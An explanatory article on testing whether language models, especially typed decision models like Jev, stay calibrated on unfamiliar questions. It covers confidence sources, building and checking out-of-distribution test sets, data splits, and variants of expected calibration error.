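# Calibration of language-model confidence on out-of-distribution questions

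## Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar questions

A language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. The model is calibrated if that probability matches how often it is right at every level of confidence. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The idea is older than language models, and Pavlovic (2025) introduces it in *Understanding Model Calibration* with an example from weather forecasting: it should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

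Calibration matters most where software acts on an answer before any person reads it. For example, a program that sorts customers' messages might accept every answer above 90% confidence and send the rest to an employee. If the model is calibrated, no more than about one in ten of the accepted answers should be wrong. *Beveridge* (2026), which describes an open-weight model for such decisions, makes this control over the error rate a design requirement. Developers of large general models seldom publish figures that would let a user check calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results, though they present the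 review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each at 80% confidence. If eight answers are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If only five are right, the model is overconfident, since its average confidence is 30 percentage points above its accuracy. If all ten are right, it is underconfident by 20 points. Ten answers are too few to show whether a model is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right about one time in eight by chance.

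A model's average confidence can also match its accuracy when the model is poorly calibrated. For example, suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 more at 60% confidence and gets 35 right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, but it is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. The usual measure, expected calibration error, therefore groups answers with similar confidence before comparing confidence with accuracy.

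Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. One right or wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that 80% was a bad estimate. The model may be in doubt because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, and the confidence number doesn't distinguish between these cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard measures treat them alike.

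Calibration is separate from ranking, which is good when right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the confidence values are inaccurate. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify mistakes. A model that is right half the time, with 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one, ranks perfectly but is badly overconfident. Sending the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer requires good ranking, while accepting every answer above 90% confidence and knowing the resulting error rate requires calibration as well. The AUC measures ranking, and neither a good AUC nor good calibration is evidence of the other.

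### From raw scores to probabilities

A language model does not compute probabilities directly. For each possible next word or word fragment (a token), or for each option in a list, the network produces a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that for K options with logits z₁ to z_K

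p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Three options with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the options in the same order but changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A model can therefore choose the same answers, with the same accuracy, at quite different levels of confidence. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) study the standard way to correct confidence without changing the answers, which is to divide all logits by one fitted number, the temperature.

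The softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and sum to one. Testing is needed to find out whether answers given a probability of 0.67 are right two times in three. The probabilities also cover only the listed options, so if the right answer is missing, the probabilities of the wrong ones still sum to one.

### Where a confidence number comes from

The most direct source of a model's confidence is the set of option probabilities just described. A tester labels the options A, B, C and so on, lets the model read the question once, and takes the softmax over the logits of those letters. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) applies this method to several open models. It reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B put 99.99% of its next-token probability on the available letters, so ignoring all other tokens discarded almost no probability.

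When the model writes its answer in free text, the tester can use the likelihood of the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, as a measure of confidence. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if every token has the same probability. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. A common correction takes the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases. The likelihood also depends on wording, since a model that could phrase the same correct answer in six ways divides its probability among them.

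One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "I am 80% sure". This works for almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than raw probabilities in instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests), but it changes with the wording of the prompt.

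Testers can also estimate confidence from agreement between repeated samples when a model is available only through a paid interface. They ask the same question ten times with some randomness switched on, and if eight of the ten answers match, they take 0.8 as the confidence. CVS Health's *Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation for a software library, demonstrates such consistency scores with Gemini 1.5 Flash on school arithmetic problems. The drawbacks are that the method needs repeated calls to the model and assigns high confidence to a mistake the model makes every time.

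A developer with access to a model's internals can train a small classifier to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. The classifier uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it processes a question. It is trained on questions with known answers, each labelled by whether the model got it right. Geuter and colleagues also trained a small readout on a language model's fixed internal states, but theirs scores the options, while this classifier judges the model's answer. The classifier depends on another labelled set, and new questions can differ from that set too.

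A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a calibration result means little unless the reader knows which measure of confidence the tester used.

### Question types and typed decision models

Much of the recent evidence, including most of the evidence on fitting a separate temperature for each type of question, comes from typed decision models. These are language models that return a probability for each listed option and write no text. TypeSafe announced the first of them, Jev, in mid-September 2026. Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the company with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. TypeSafe calls these models System One models, and *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) traces the name to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgement.

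A request to Jev contains a text and one or more questions about it, each with a fixed set of answers. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) describes a request about a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had contractors to pay by Friday. "Which team should handle this ticket?" is a choice question with four teams as options, and Jev gave billing a probability of 0.97. Jev also answered two yes/no questions, a type TypeSafe calls "noul". It gave yes a probability of 0.89 for "Does the customer need a reply today?" and 0.07 for whether the customer was asking for a refund, so its answer to the refund question was no, with 93% confidence.

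A score question asks for one of several ordered levels, here levels of customer frustration: calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry. Jev gave "frustrated" a probability of 0.66 and also returned an expected level of 2.34, which *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains as the average of the level numbers, counted from zero and weighted by their probabilities. Unlike the options in a choice question, such as billing and sales, the levels of a score are ordered, so mistaking an angry customer for a frustrated one is a smaller error than mistaking him for a calm one.

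A tester has to be careful with the field that Jev labels "confidence". *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula for choice questions, in which K is the number of options and p the highest probability:

c = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The confidence field is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. A top probability of 0.80 becomes 0.73 with four options and 0.60 with two, so a calibrated model would look underconfident if this field were compared with accuracy. For score questions, the field also depends on where the remaining probability lies. Probability on a neighbouring level lowers it less than probability on a distant one. *Beveridge* uses "confidence" in its ordinary sense, the probability of the most likely option, which is the number a calibration test needs.

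TypeSafe, Jev's vendor, has published neither the model's weights nor its training data. Its claim that every answer comes with calibrated probabilities appears in Almeida (2026), *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, which credits a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, objected that no public test backed the claim. Independent evidence began to appear within weeks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports good calibration for choice questions across 37 datasets. On the other side, Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, cites an experiment in which Jev's yes/no probabilities were much better calibrated than its choice probabilities on the same problem. If that holds more widely, a single calibration figure for all question types would hide the difference.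 *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of Jev as a detector of network intrusions, sensibly concludes that a fixed list of answers makes a model easier to build into software, but that the reliability of its probabilities still has to be tested.

Open models followed quickly. Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, counts about 150 on one public leaderboard. In the designs he compares, an existing language model reads the text, the question and the options, and a small readout produces one logit per option for the softmax. These open models are much more useful than Jev for calibration research, because their developers can state which questions they used for the additional training and which they held out.

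### What "unfamiliar" can mean

In machine learning, a question is out of distribution if it comes from a different source, task, format or difficulty than the data behind the model. This is easy to check for a small classifier with one labelled training set. But a large language model is first pretrained on a body of text so large, and usually so poorly documented, that hardly anyone outside the developer can tell what was in it. In practice, "unfamiliar" can therefore be defined relative to either the labelled training set for the task, if the developer discloses it, or the calibration split, which is the set of labelled questions set aside for fitting temperatures.

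A question can differ in kind from a model's training data, its calibration data, or both. If a developer trains a decision model on support tickets and product reviews, then fits its temperature on a separate batch of tickets, questions about reviews resemble the training data but not the calibration data, and questions about tenancy agreements resemble neither. If the developer instead fits the temperature on tenancy agreements, further questions about them differ only from the training data. Geuter and colleagues took this last approach with their own models, fitting temperatures on held-out task families, which are whole kinds of task excluded from training. A temperature fitted this way at least reflects how the model behaves on tasks it was not trained on, but a test on the same families would still overstate how well calibrated the model is on other unfamiliar tasks.

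A question can be new to a model but still of a familiar kind. Geuter and colleagues built a validation set of 2,352 questions, 599 of them generated by a program, and ran the same program with new random seeds to produce 28,442 of their training questions. They removed overlapping wording, so no training question repeats a test text, but the models were still trained on many questions of the same kind as those 599. Rastogi separated the two sets more cleanly, using 15 public sources for training and holding out five others. Replacing his smallest language model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, with one of 4 billion raised accuracy by 4 points on the training sources and by 11 on the held-out ones, which suggests that the held-out questions do differ in what they require. However, the held-out datasets may have been in both models' pretraining data.

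The doubt is larger with a closed model. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* found that Jev did better on the calculation-heavy questions of MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam, than on the rest, while two open models showed no such pattern. Probes ruled out shallow memorisation, but not the possibility that Jev had memorised pairs of questions and answers. Geuter and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a public set of synthetic questions on which Jev scored 97.2%. A model that has memorised the answers to such a set will be confident and right, so it will look well calibrated there, but the memorised answers will not help it with new questions.

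Confidence can differ from accuracy on unfamiliar questions because nothing in training or temperature fitting ties the two together on those questions. Training favors high probability on the right answer and heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but only on the questions in the training set. Fitting a temperature then corrects the level of confidence, but only for the questions in the calibration split. In a yes/no question, a gap of about 1.4 between the two logits gives 80% confidence. Answers with that gap may be right 80% of the time on the developer's tickets but only half the time on tenancy agreements, where the network may produce the same gap in response to superficial cues, and no step in the procedure would detect the drop in accuracy.

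Confidence can stop matching accuracy even when each question looks ordinary. Molas argues that calibration depends on the data as much as on the model, using a spam filter as his example. Suppose the filter is calibrated on mail that is half spam, so that 70% of the messages it calls spam at 70% confidence are spam. A company then uses it on the same sorts of messages, but only a tenth of its mail is spam. The filter treats every message as before, but by Bayes' rule only about 21% of the messages at that confidence level are now spam.

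Molas's argument supports the claim that no fixed assignment of probabilities can be calibrated for every mixture of questions. This is narrower than his conclusion that Jev's probabilities cannot be calibrated for data TypeSafe has never seen. A fixed assignment may still be close enough to calibrated for a particular mixture, but checking this requires labelled questions from that mixture.

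## Assembling a test set of unfamiliar questions

To test whether a model stays calibrated on unfamiliar questions, a tester first has to decide what should be unfamiliar about them. The text, the task, the subject, the wording or the difficulty can be new, and a model may stay calibrated under one of these changes but not another. If several change at once, the tester can't tell which one caused a rise in calibration error.

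*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of seven programs that write questions about support tickets, phishing emails, system logs and similar material. The programs work out each answer by applying a stated rule to facts recorded in the template. They draw a question's content and any alteration to it from separate streams of random numbers, so every altered question has an unaltered twin that is otherwise identical.

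### Kinds of shift

New questions from a known task are the mildest shift. They show whether a model has merely memorised its training questions, but a model can pass this test without any skill that carries over to other data. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) asked models which of six emotions a social media post expresses. Two open decision models, decider-2b and its adaptation this-that-model-1.0, were right about 80% of the time, against 50% for Jev. The training data of decider-2b included other posts from the same collection. The lead persisted on the 468 of 498 test posts whose text did not occur in that training data, but it nearly disappeared on Reddit comments from another collection, GoEmotions, where the two models scored 62% and 61% and Jev scored 60%. The first collection took its labels from hashtags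 and the second from agreement between human raters, so the two models had probably learned how the first collection assigns labels.

A held-out task family removes this advantage, because no training question asks for the same kind of judgement. It also most closely matches what happens when a company puts a ready-made model to a new use. However, papers use "held out" for quite different degrees of unfamiliarity. *Beveridge* reports results on public datasets that are absent from its training data, but the training data include related tasks on emotions and customers' intents, so only some of the datasets are new task families. Where developers disclose their training data, a tester can choose two benchmarks so that each model has trained on only one of them. Rafe and Das did this with two collections of customer requests: decider-2b had trained on CLINC-150, and the open Kev models had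 trained on Banking77.

Test questions can cover a new subject while keeping the task the same. One of the *Beveridge* models chooses the next step for a program that operates web pages. It was tested on four kinds of site that were absent from training: cars, courses, events and libraries. Training on other kinds of site raised accuracy on these four from 49.4% to 98.2%, so what the model learned carried over almost completely. But the same rule-based program wrote the training and test pages, so the change of subject was narrow.

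Rewording a question can change a model's accuracy even when the correct answer stays the same. Sharma and colleagues gave Jev one rule for setting the priority of a support ticket in six wordings, and its accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6%. Unless confidence changes by the same amount, calibration error also differs between wordings, so the error measured on one wording is a poor estimate for another. Reversing the order of the options can change answers too. When Geuter and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained for such decisions, it changed its answer on about 6% of choice and yes/no questions. A hosted model may also answer an identical request differently from one day to the next, so Rafe and Das sent Jev the same 40 texts five times and compared this variation with the effect of renaming the options.

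Questions can become harder even when the text stays the same. In *Typedbench*, a few keywords in a ticket determine which team should handle it, while the priority depends on a rule that combines the issue's urgency, whether the customer is angry and the customer's service tier. The largest Kev model chose the team almost perfectly but got the priority right only 56.5% of the time. Harder questions tend to expose overconfidence, since accuracy falls and confidence doesn't necessarily fall with it. A longer list of options also makes a question harder. Rafe and Das asked about the same 600 requests with 5, 20, 50 and 150 options, always including the right one. They repeated the test with two other random selections of wrong options to avoid mistaking the effect of a few easily confused options for an effect of the list's length.

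A tester can change the share of "yes" answers by resampling existing questions. Sharma and colleagues asked models whether the customer in a ticket was angry, and resampled the tickets so that the right answer was yes for 20%, 50% or 80% of them. Jev's average probability of yes was 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77, close to the true shares. Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters, averaged 0.14, 0.26 and 0.36, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. The mix hardly matters for Jev because it answered all these questions correctly and with high confidence. The test is more informative for models that are often unsure, like the spam filter in Molas's example.

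A tester can also remove the right option from a multiple-choice question. If the remaining options include "none of the above", that becomes the right answer and the question is an ordinary one. Otherwise every answer is wrong, so the calibration error on these questions equals the model's average confidence. It makes sense to report them separately, since they raise the overall calibration error by an amount that depends mostly on how many the tester included.

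### What OpenDecisions contains

OpenDecisions, the validation set of 2,352 questions from Geuter and colleagues, combines several of these shifts. They designed it to match the make-up of JevBench, a public leaderboard for decision models whose maintainers have released only 231 questions. It has 1,178 choice, 586 yes/no and 588 score questions at four levels of difficulty. The questions are in 23 languages, though 78% are in English. They fall into 11 families:

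| Family | Questions | Who or what wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Routing requests to models or teams | 694 | language models (391), real users (281), a program (22) |
| Multilingual decisions | 422 | language models (393), real users (29) |
| Fairness pairs | 236 | language models |
| Business use cases | 213 | language models (193), a program (20) |
| Counting traps | 162 | a program |
| Negation pairs | 160 | a program |
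| Same question with options reordered | 120 | language models |
| Same question with one detail changed | 110 | language models |
| Composite rules | 106 | a program |
| Calibration, generated | 94 | a program |
| Calibration | 35 | a program |
| All | 2,352 | language models (1,443), a program (599), real users (310) |

The exact probability of each answer is known for every question in the two calibration families. Code computed the labels for the program-written questions, and a panel of three open models checked the remaining labels. This check also removed questions on which the models disagreed.

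The program that generated part of the training data also generated all 557 questions in five of the families. For the models Geuter and colleagues trained, these are new questions from a familiar task. The other families are less familiar, and the next step is to check how much less.

### Checking that the questions are unfamiliar

The simplest check is a search for exact copies. Geuter and colleagues compared OpenDecisions with their 261,561 training questions, first by the complete question and then by the supporting text alone, and repeated both searches after standardising spaces and character codes. They found no match. They ran this comparison and the ones below on an earlier draw of 2,389 questions, which included every question in the final set.

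Exact matching misses copies with small changes, which template-filling programs produce in bulk. To train a small classifier for comparison, Sharma and colleagues generated 6,000 phishing emails with a new random seed. Of their 500 test emails, 273 appeared word for word among the 6,000, and 493 matched when digits were ignored. The program can write only about 590 texts that differ in more than their digits. After they removed the 3,930 emails that matched a test email and trained the classifier on the rest, it still answered every test question correctly, presumably because the remaining emails came from the same templates. A new seed therefore doesn't guarantee new questions, and the task can remain familiar even after the copies are removed.

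A search for shared word sequences finds copies that have been slightly edited. Geuter and colleagues removed a model-written training question if it shared at least two eight-word sequences with a test question. *Beveridge* sets the limit at a 50% overlap in 13-word sequences. Shorter sequences catch more copies but also more stock phrases, so no threshold is right for every dataset. In a separate check on public datasets, Geuter and colleagues found 52 questions that shared a 13-word sequence with their training data, but kept them because the shared words were only template wording.

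To measure similarity beyond copied phrases, they gave every word in a question a weight. In this scheme, called TF–IDF, the weight grows with how often the word occurs in the question and shrinks with how many questions contain it, so "refund" counts for more than "the". The similarity of two questions with weights a and b is the cosine

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√(Σ aᵢ²) · √(Σ bᵢ²)),

which is 0 if they share no words and 1 if their weights are proportional.

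For each OpenDecisions question, Geuter and colleagues looked up the most similar training question, and the median similarity was 0.240. For comparison, they set aside 2,389 training questions and searched for the closest match to each among the remaining 259,172, which gave a median of 0.555. That median fell to 0.440 when they excluded training questions that share a supporting text. The gap also remained when they compared only questions of the same type. The typical OpenDecisions question is therefore much less similar to the training data than a set-aside training question is. But even when the median is low, a few hundred questions may have close matches in training, so a tester should also read through the most similar pairs.

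Geuter and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from a question's words whether it came from the training data or from OpenDecisions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it recognised correctly in each set, was 90.8%. Guessing would give 50%, and a score near that would have been a clear warning that the two sets were too similar. The two sets clearly differ in wording. But formatting or the mix of tasks could account for much of the score, as they acknowledge, so it is only weak evidence that the questions are of a new kind.

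All these checks compare words, so they can miss paraphrases. For example, "Is the customer calm?" and "Is the tone free of anger?" mean the same thing but share few words. The checks also can't rule out overlap with the underlying models' pretraining data or detect influences outside the text. For example, Qwen3.8-27B supplied target probabilities for the training data and was also part of the panel that checked the OpenDecisions labels, which may favour models trained to imitate it.

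Shared skills are the most serious gap, because the program-written questions pass the exact-match check even though the models practised on thousands like them. The models that Geuter and colleagues trained have the highest accuracy outright in only three families, counting traps, composite rules and generated calibration questions, all of which the program wrote. When they left the program's questions out of training, their largest model lost 1.8 points on a 100-point combined score for accuracy and calibration. The effect on the whole set is modest, but a calibration figure for those three families alone would be a poor guide to calibration on unfamiliar tasks.

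### Dividing the data

A calibration test needs four separate sets of questions. The developer trains the model on the training set, fits the temperature on the calibration split, and uses a selection set for every choice between methods, such as how long to train or which model to keep. The tester uses the test set once, to produce the published figures.

Developers often use the same data as both the calibration split and the selection set. Rastogi set aside every fifth row of each training source's validation data (a row is one text with all its questions). He used these rows both to fit temperatures and to choose learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model. *Beveridge* uses one validation mix to pick the best saved version of a model and to fit its temperatures. If the selected version did well on those questions partly by luck, the fitted temperature will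 leave it slightly too confident. The harm is small when there are only a few options to choose from.

If labelled questions are scarce, cross-fitting lets the tester use each one for both fitting and testing. The tester divides the questions into five parts, fits a temperature on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Rafe and Das did this with CLINC-150. They had good reason to refit, because the developer of decider-2b had fitted the model's built-in temperature on a pool of questions that included 201 of their 800 test items. Cross-fitting never tests a temperature on the questions used to fit it, but the fitting and test questions still come from one dataset, so the result shows how well the model can be calibrated for a task with labelled examples.

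A calibration split drawn from the training tasks is an easier test than one drawn from held-out task families. Suppose a model averages 90% confidence on all tasks, but is right on 85% of new questions from its training tasks and 70% of questions from other tasks. A temperature fitted on the training tasks lowers its average confidence to about 85%. The model then looks well calibrated on those tasks but is still about 15 points overconfident on the others, and testing it on more questions from the training tasks would not reveal this.

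Rastogi derived his temperatures only from the 15 training sources, and calibration was worse on the five held-out sources. His main small model had an expected calibration error of 0.034 on new questions from the training sources and 0.069 on questions from the held-out ones. His other designs had errors of 0.033 to 0.034 on the training sources and 0.057 to 0.077 on the held-out ones.

Questions from the training tasks can also give a misleading ranking of models. Geuter and colleagues tried to predict the leaderboard scores of four systems not used to build OpenDecisions. Their predictions were off by 3.0 points when based on OpenDecisions and by 16.2 when based on 3,884 questions like their training data. The exact figures are uncertain with only four systems, but the difference is large. They fitted the temperatures of their first release on questions like the training data and those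 of the second on held-out families.

### Keeping related questions together

Questions that share a text or a template, or that form a pair, should go to the same side of every split. Otherwise a model may train on one question about a ticket and be tested on another about the same ticket. The *Beveridge* developers never divide families of near-identical cases between training and evaluation, and their generated test cases use templates and rule wordings that don't occur in training. Pairs should also be kept or removed together during cleaning. If one half of an OpenDecisions pair failed the label check, Geuter and colleagues removed both.

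Groups of related questions also affect how certain a result is. Testers usually estimate this certainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, recompute the calibration error, and do this a thousand times or more. The spread of the results indicates how much the figure depends on the particular questions. If testers draw questions one at a time, they treat each as independent evidence, so the spread comes out too small when questions are related. For a benchmark with 2,000 questions about 400 texts, Rafe and Das therefore draw whole texts, each with all five of its questions. Rastogi likewise draws whole rows, which hold up to 13 questions each.

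The loss of information is easy to estimate for an average such as accuracy. If n questions fall into groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. The 500 support tickets in *Typedbench* come from 15 templates, or about 33 tickets per template. If the correlation were 0.3, they would be worth about 47 independent tickets. Sharma and colleagues resample whole templates when they estimate the cost of a model's decisions, but single tickets when they compare accuracy between models. Resampling single tickets is reasonable for a claim about more tickets from the same 15 templates. For a claim about tickets in general, those intervals are probably too narrow.

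### Tuning on the test set

A test set can become familiar even if none of its questions enter the training data. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good training settings, and each test score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points above that setting's true level. If the developer keeps that setting and reports the same score, the extra 1.5 points will look like progress. Repeatedly choosing settings by their test scores also favours those that suit the test's particular mix of tasks. That gain is real but may not extend to other tasks.

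Geuter and colleagues disclose that they chose some training settings, including the length of training, on OpenDecisions. For their largest model, the calibration score peaked at 94.2 out of 100 after 1,500 training steps and fell to 91.8 after 3,000, while the accuracy score kept rising until 2,400. They released the 1,500-step version. Its good calibration on OpenDecisions therefore comes partly from stopping training when calibration on those same questions was best. Rival systems also benefited somewhat, because the comparison includes each one with or without a fitted temperature, whichever scored higher on OpenDecisions.

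They therefore also tested on questions that had played no part in these choices. On OpenDecisions, their largest model leads Jev by 8.9 points on the combined score. On seven public datasets with 9,212 questions, it averages 88.2% accuracy against 88.0% for Jev, and its mean calibration error on six of them is 0.062 against 0.066. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the model also leads by 8.6 points on the 231 public JevBench questions, which they did not use for selection. But OpenDecisions copies the make-up of JevBench, so the advantage may be specific to that mix of tasks.

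Rastogi's held-out sources similarly lost a little of their independence because he used them to choose the number of training passes. In a pilot run, a third pass through the training data raised accuracy on the training sources by about half a point but lowered it on the held-out sources by 0.7 to 2.0 points, so he stopped after two. This was sensible for a model meant for new tasks, and a single such decision does little damage. *Beveridge* is stricter and uses each of its 19 test sets only once, after training. A developer who needs repeated feedback on unfamiliar tasks can reserve some held-out families for selection and leave others untouched until the final test.

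## Computing the calibration error

Once the test set is fixed, the tester runs the model on every question and records its confidence and whether its answer was right. The most widely used measure, expected calibration error (ECE), needs nothing else. The tester sorts the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence, and finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

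ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. One bin contains 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 36 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.90 and the gap is 0.05. The other bin contains 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.70, and 36 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, so confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average.

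### The direction of the error

A reliability diagram shows which bins the error comes from by plotting each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence, as a point or bar. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the points (0.95, 0.90) and (0.70, 0.60) are both below the diagonal.

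A bin with only five answers can fall far from the diagonal by chance, so a good diagram also shows how many answers each point is based on. Sharma and colleagues draw an uncertainty band around each bin. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026), a report on a family of open Chinese-language decision models, leaves out bins with fewer than 200 answers.

ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. To find the direction, the tester subtracts accuracy from mean confidence over all the answers. In the example, this signed gap is 0.80 − 0.72 = +0.08, which means the model is overconfident. It equals the ECE because the model is overconfident in both bins. When a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the gaps partly or fully cancel, and the signed gap is smaller than the ECE. The earlier model, which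 was 10 points overconfident on half its answers and 10 points underconfident on the rest, has an ECE of 0.10 and a signed gap of zero.

Reporting the gap between mean confidence and accuracy alongside ECE helps show how much of the error is overconfidence. On general-knowledge and everyday questions, one of Yan and Guo's 4-billion-parameter models had an ECE of 2.89%, and its mean confidence was also 2.89 points above its accuracy. Nearly all of its error was therefore overconfidence, which is the easiest kind to correct.

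### Errors that cancel inside a bin

ECE can be zero for a badly calibrated model, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.9 to 1.0. Half of its answers have a confidence of 0.91, and all of them are correct. The other half have a confidence of 0.99, and 90% of them are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though each half is off by 0.09 and the more confident answers are less accurate.

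Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) constructed a more extreme case in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. A model gives 450 answers with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all right. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where mean confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With fifteen bins, an edge at 0.533 separates the two groups and the ECE rises to 0.465.

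Real data are seldom this neat, but a low ECE from a few wide bins is still weak evidence of good calibration. A small improvement in ECE may only mean that more errors now cancel.

### Choosing bins, or doing without them

Most published figures use bins of equal width. Sharma and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into fifteen bins, as do Yan and Guo. Because models tend to be very confident, one or two bins at the top often hold most of the answers and the others hold hardly any. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this because they are narrow where answers are common, but they are wide where answers are rare. If 90 of 100 answers are above 0.95 and the other ten are spread between 0.5 and 0.95, ten equal-count bins put those ten in a single bin, where large errors can cancel.

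ECE also depends on the number of bins. More bins leave less room for cancellation, but each holds fewer answers. Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to ECE, so it tends to be too high in small samples. In Pavlovic's toy example of nine answers, ECE is 0.104 with five equal-width bins and 0.176 with ten. One answer has a confidence of exactly 0.70, and moving it from the bin below that edge to the bin above raises the ten-bin result to 0.236. Values on a bin edge are common when a model states its confidence in round numbers such as 70% or 80%. In that case, it is better to treat each stated value as its own bin.

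To test how much these choices matter, Nixon and colleagues ranked eight methods for correcting an image classifier's confidence, using 32 variants of the calibration error. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one variant. They also varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. Agreement averaged 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. This favours equal-count bins for comparing methods, though the evidence comes from one classifier on one set of images. Equal-width bins are still better for comparing results with published figures, provided the number of bins is the same.

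The root-mean-square version squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) · (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

Root-mean-square calibration error gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy than ECE does. A model that is off by 0.05 on every answer has an ECE of 0.05. So does a model that is off by 0.50 on a tenth of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Their root-mean-square errors are 0.05 and 0.16, respectively. The root-mean-square error is the better choice when one badly miscalibrated range would do more harm than a slight error everywhere. Nixon and colleagues recommend it, but in their test its rankings changed more with the number of bins than ECE's did. ECE is also easier to explain because it is the average gap in percentage points.

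Smoothed versions don't use bins. They compare each answer's confidence with the results of all answers at similar confidence, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The tester must choose how quickly the weight falls with distance, and *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) points out that this choice replaces the choice of bins. *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) found that the result depended heavily on the weighting function and reported a binned figure beside it. The more recent smooth ECE sets how quickly the weight falls automatically, based on the size of the calibration error, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) explains.

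Smoothing also prevents tiny changes in confidence from causing large changes in the measured error. Suppose a model gives a 0.501 probability of yes whenever the right answer is yes, and 0.499 whenever it is no. If the tester treats each value separately, the ECE is 0.499. But if half the answers are yes, moving every probability by 0.001 to exactly 0.5 makes the model perfectly calibrated. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that a model can be arbitrarily close to a calibrated one and still have an ECE of nearly one half. Binning makes the result in this example depend on the number of bins. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5 that separates the two values, so the ECE is 0.499, while fifteen put both values in the same bin and give an ECE of about zero. A smoothed measure gives a value near zero regardless of where the bin edges would fall.

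For most tests, calibration error computed with fifteen equal-width bins is a sensible main measure because other papers use it. Sharma and colleagues also report the smooth calibration error. If an equal-count or smoothed version ranks two models differently, the difference between them depends too much on the choice of measure to be reliable.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Pooling different kinds of questions can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence on one kind cancels underconfidence on another. If a model is 10 points overconfident on 500 multiple-choice questions and 10 points underconfident on 500 yes/no questions, all at the same confidence, the pooled ECE is zero. Narrower bins don't help, because all 1,000 answers still fall in the same bin.

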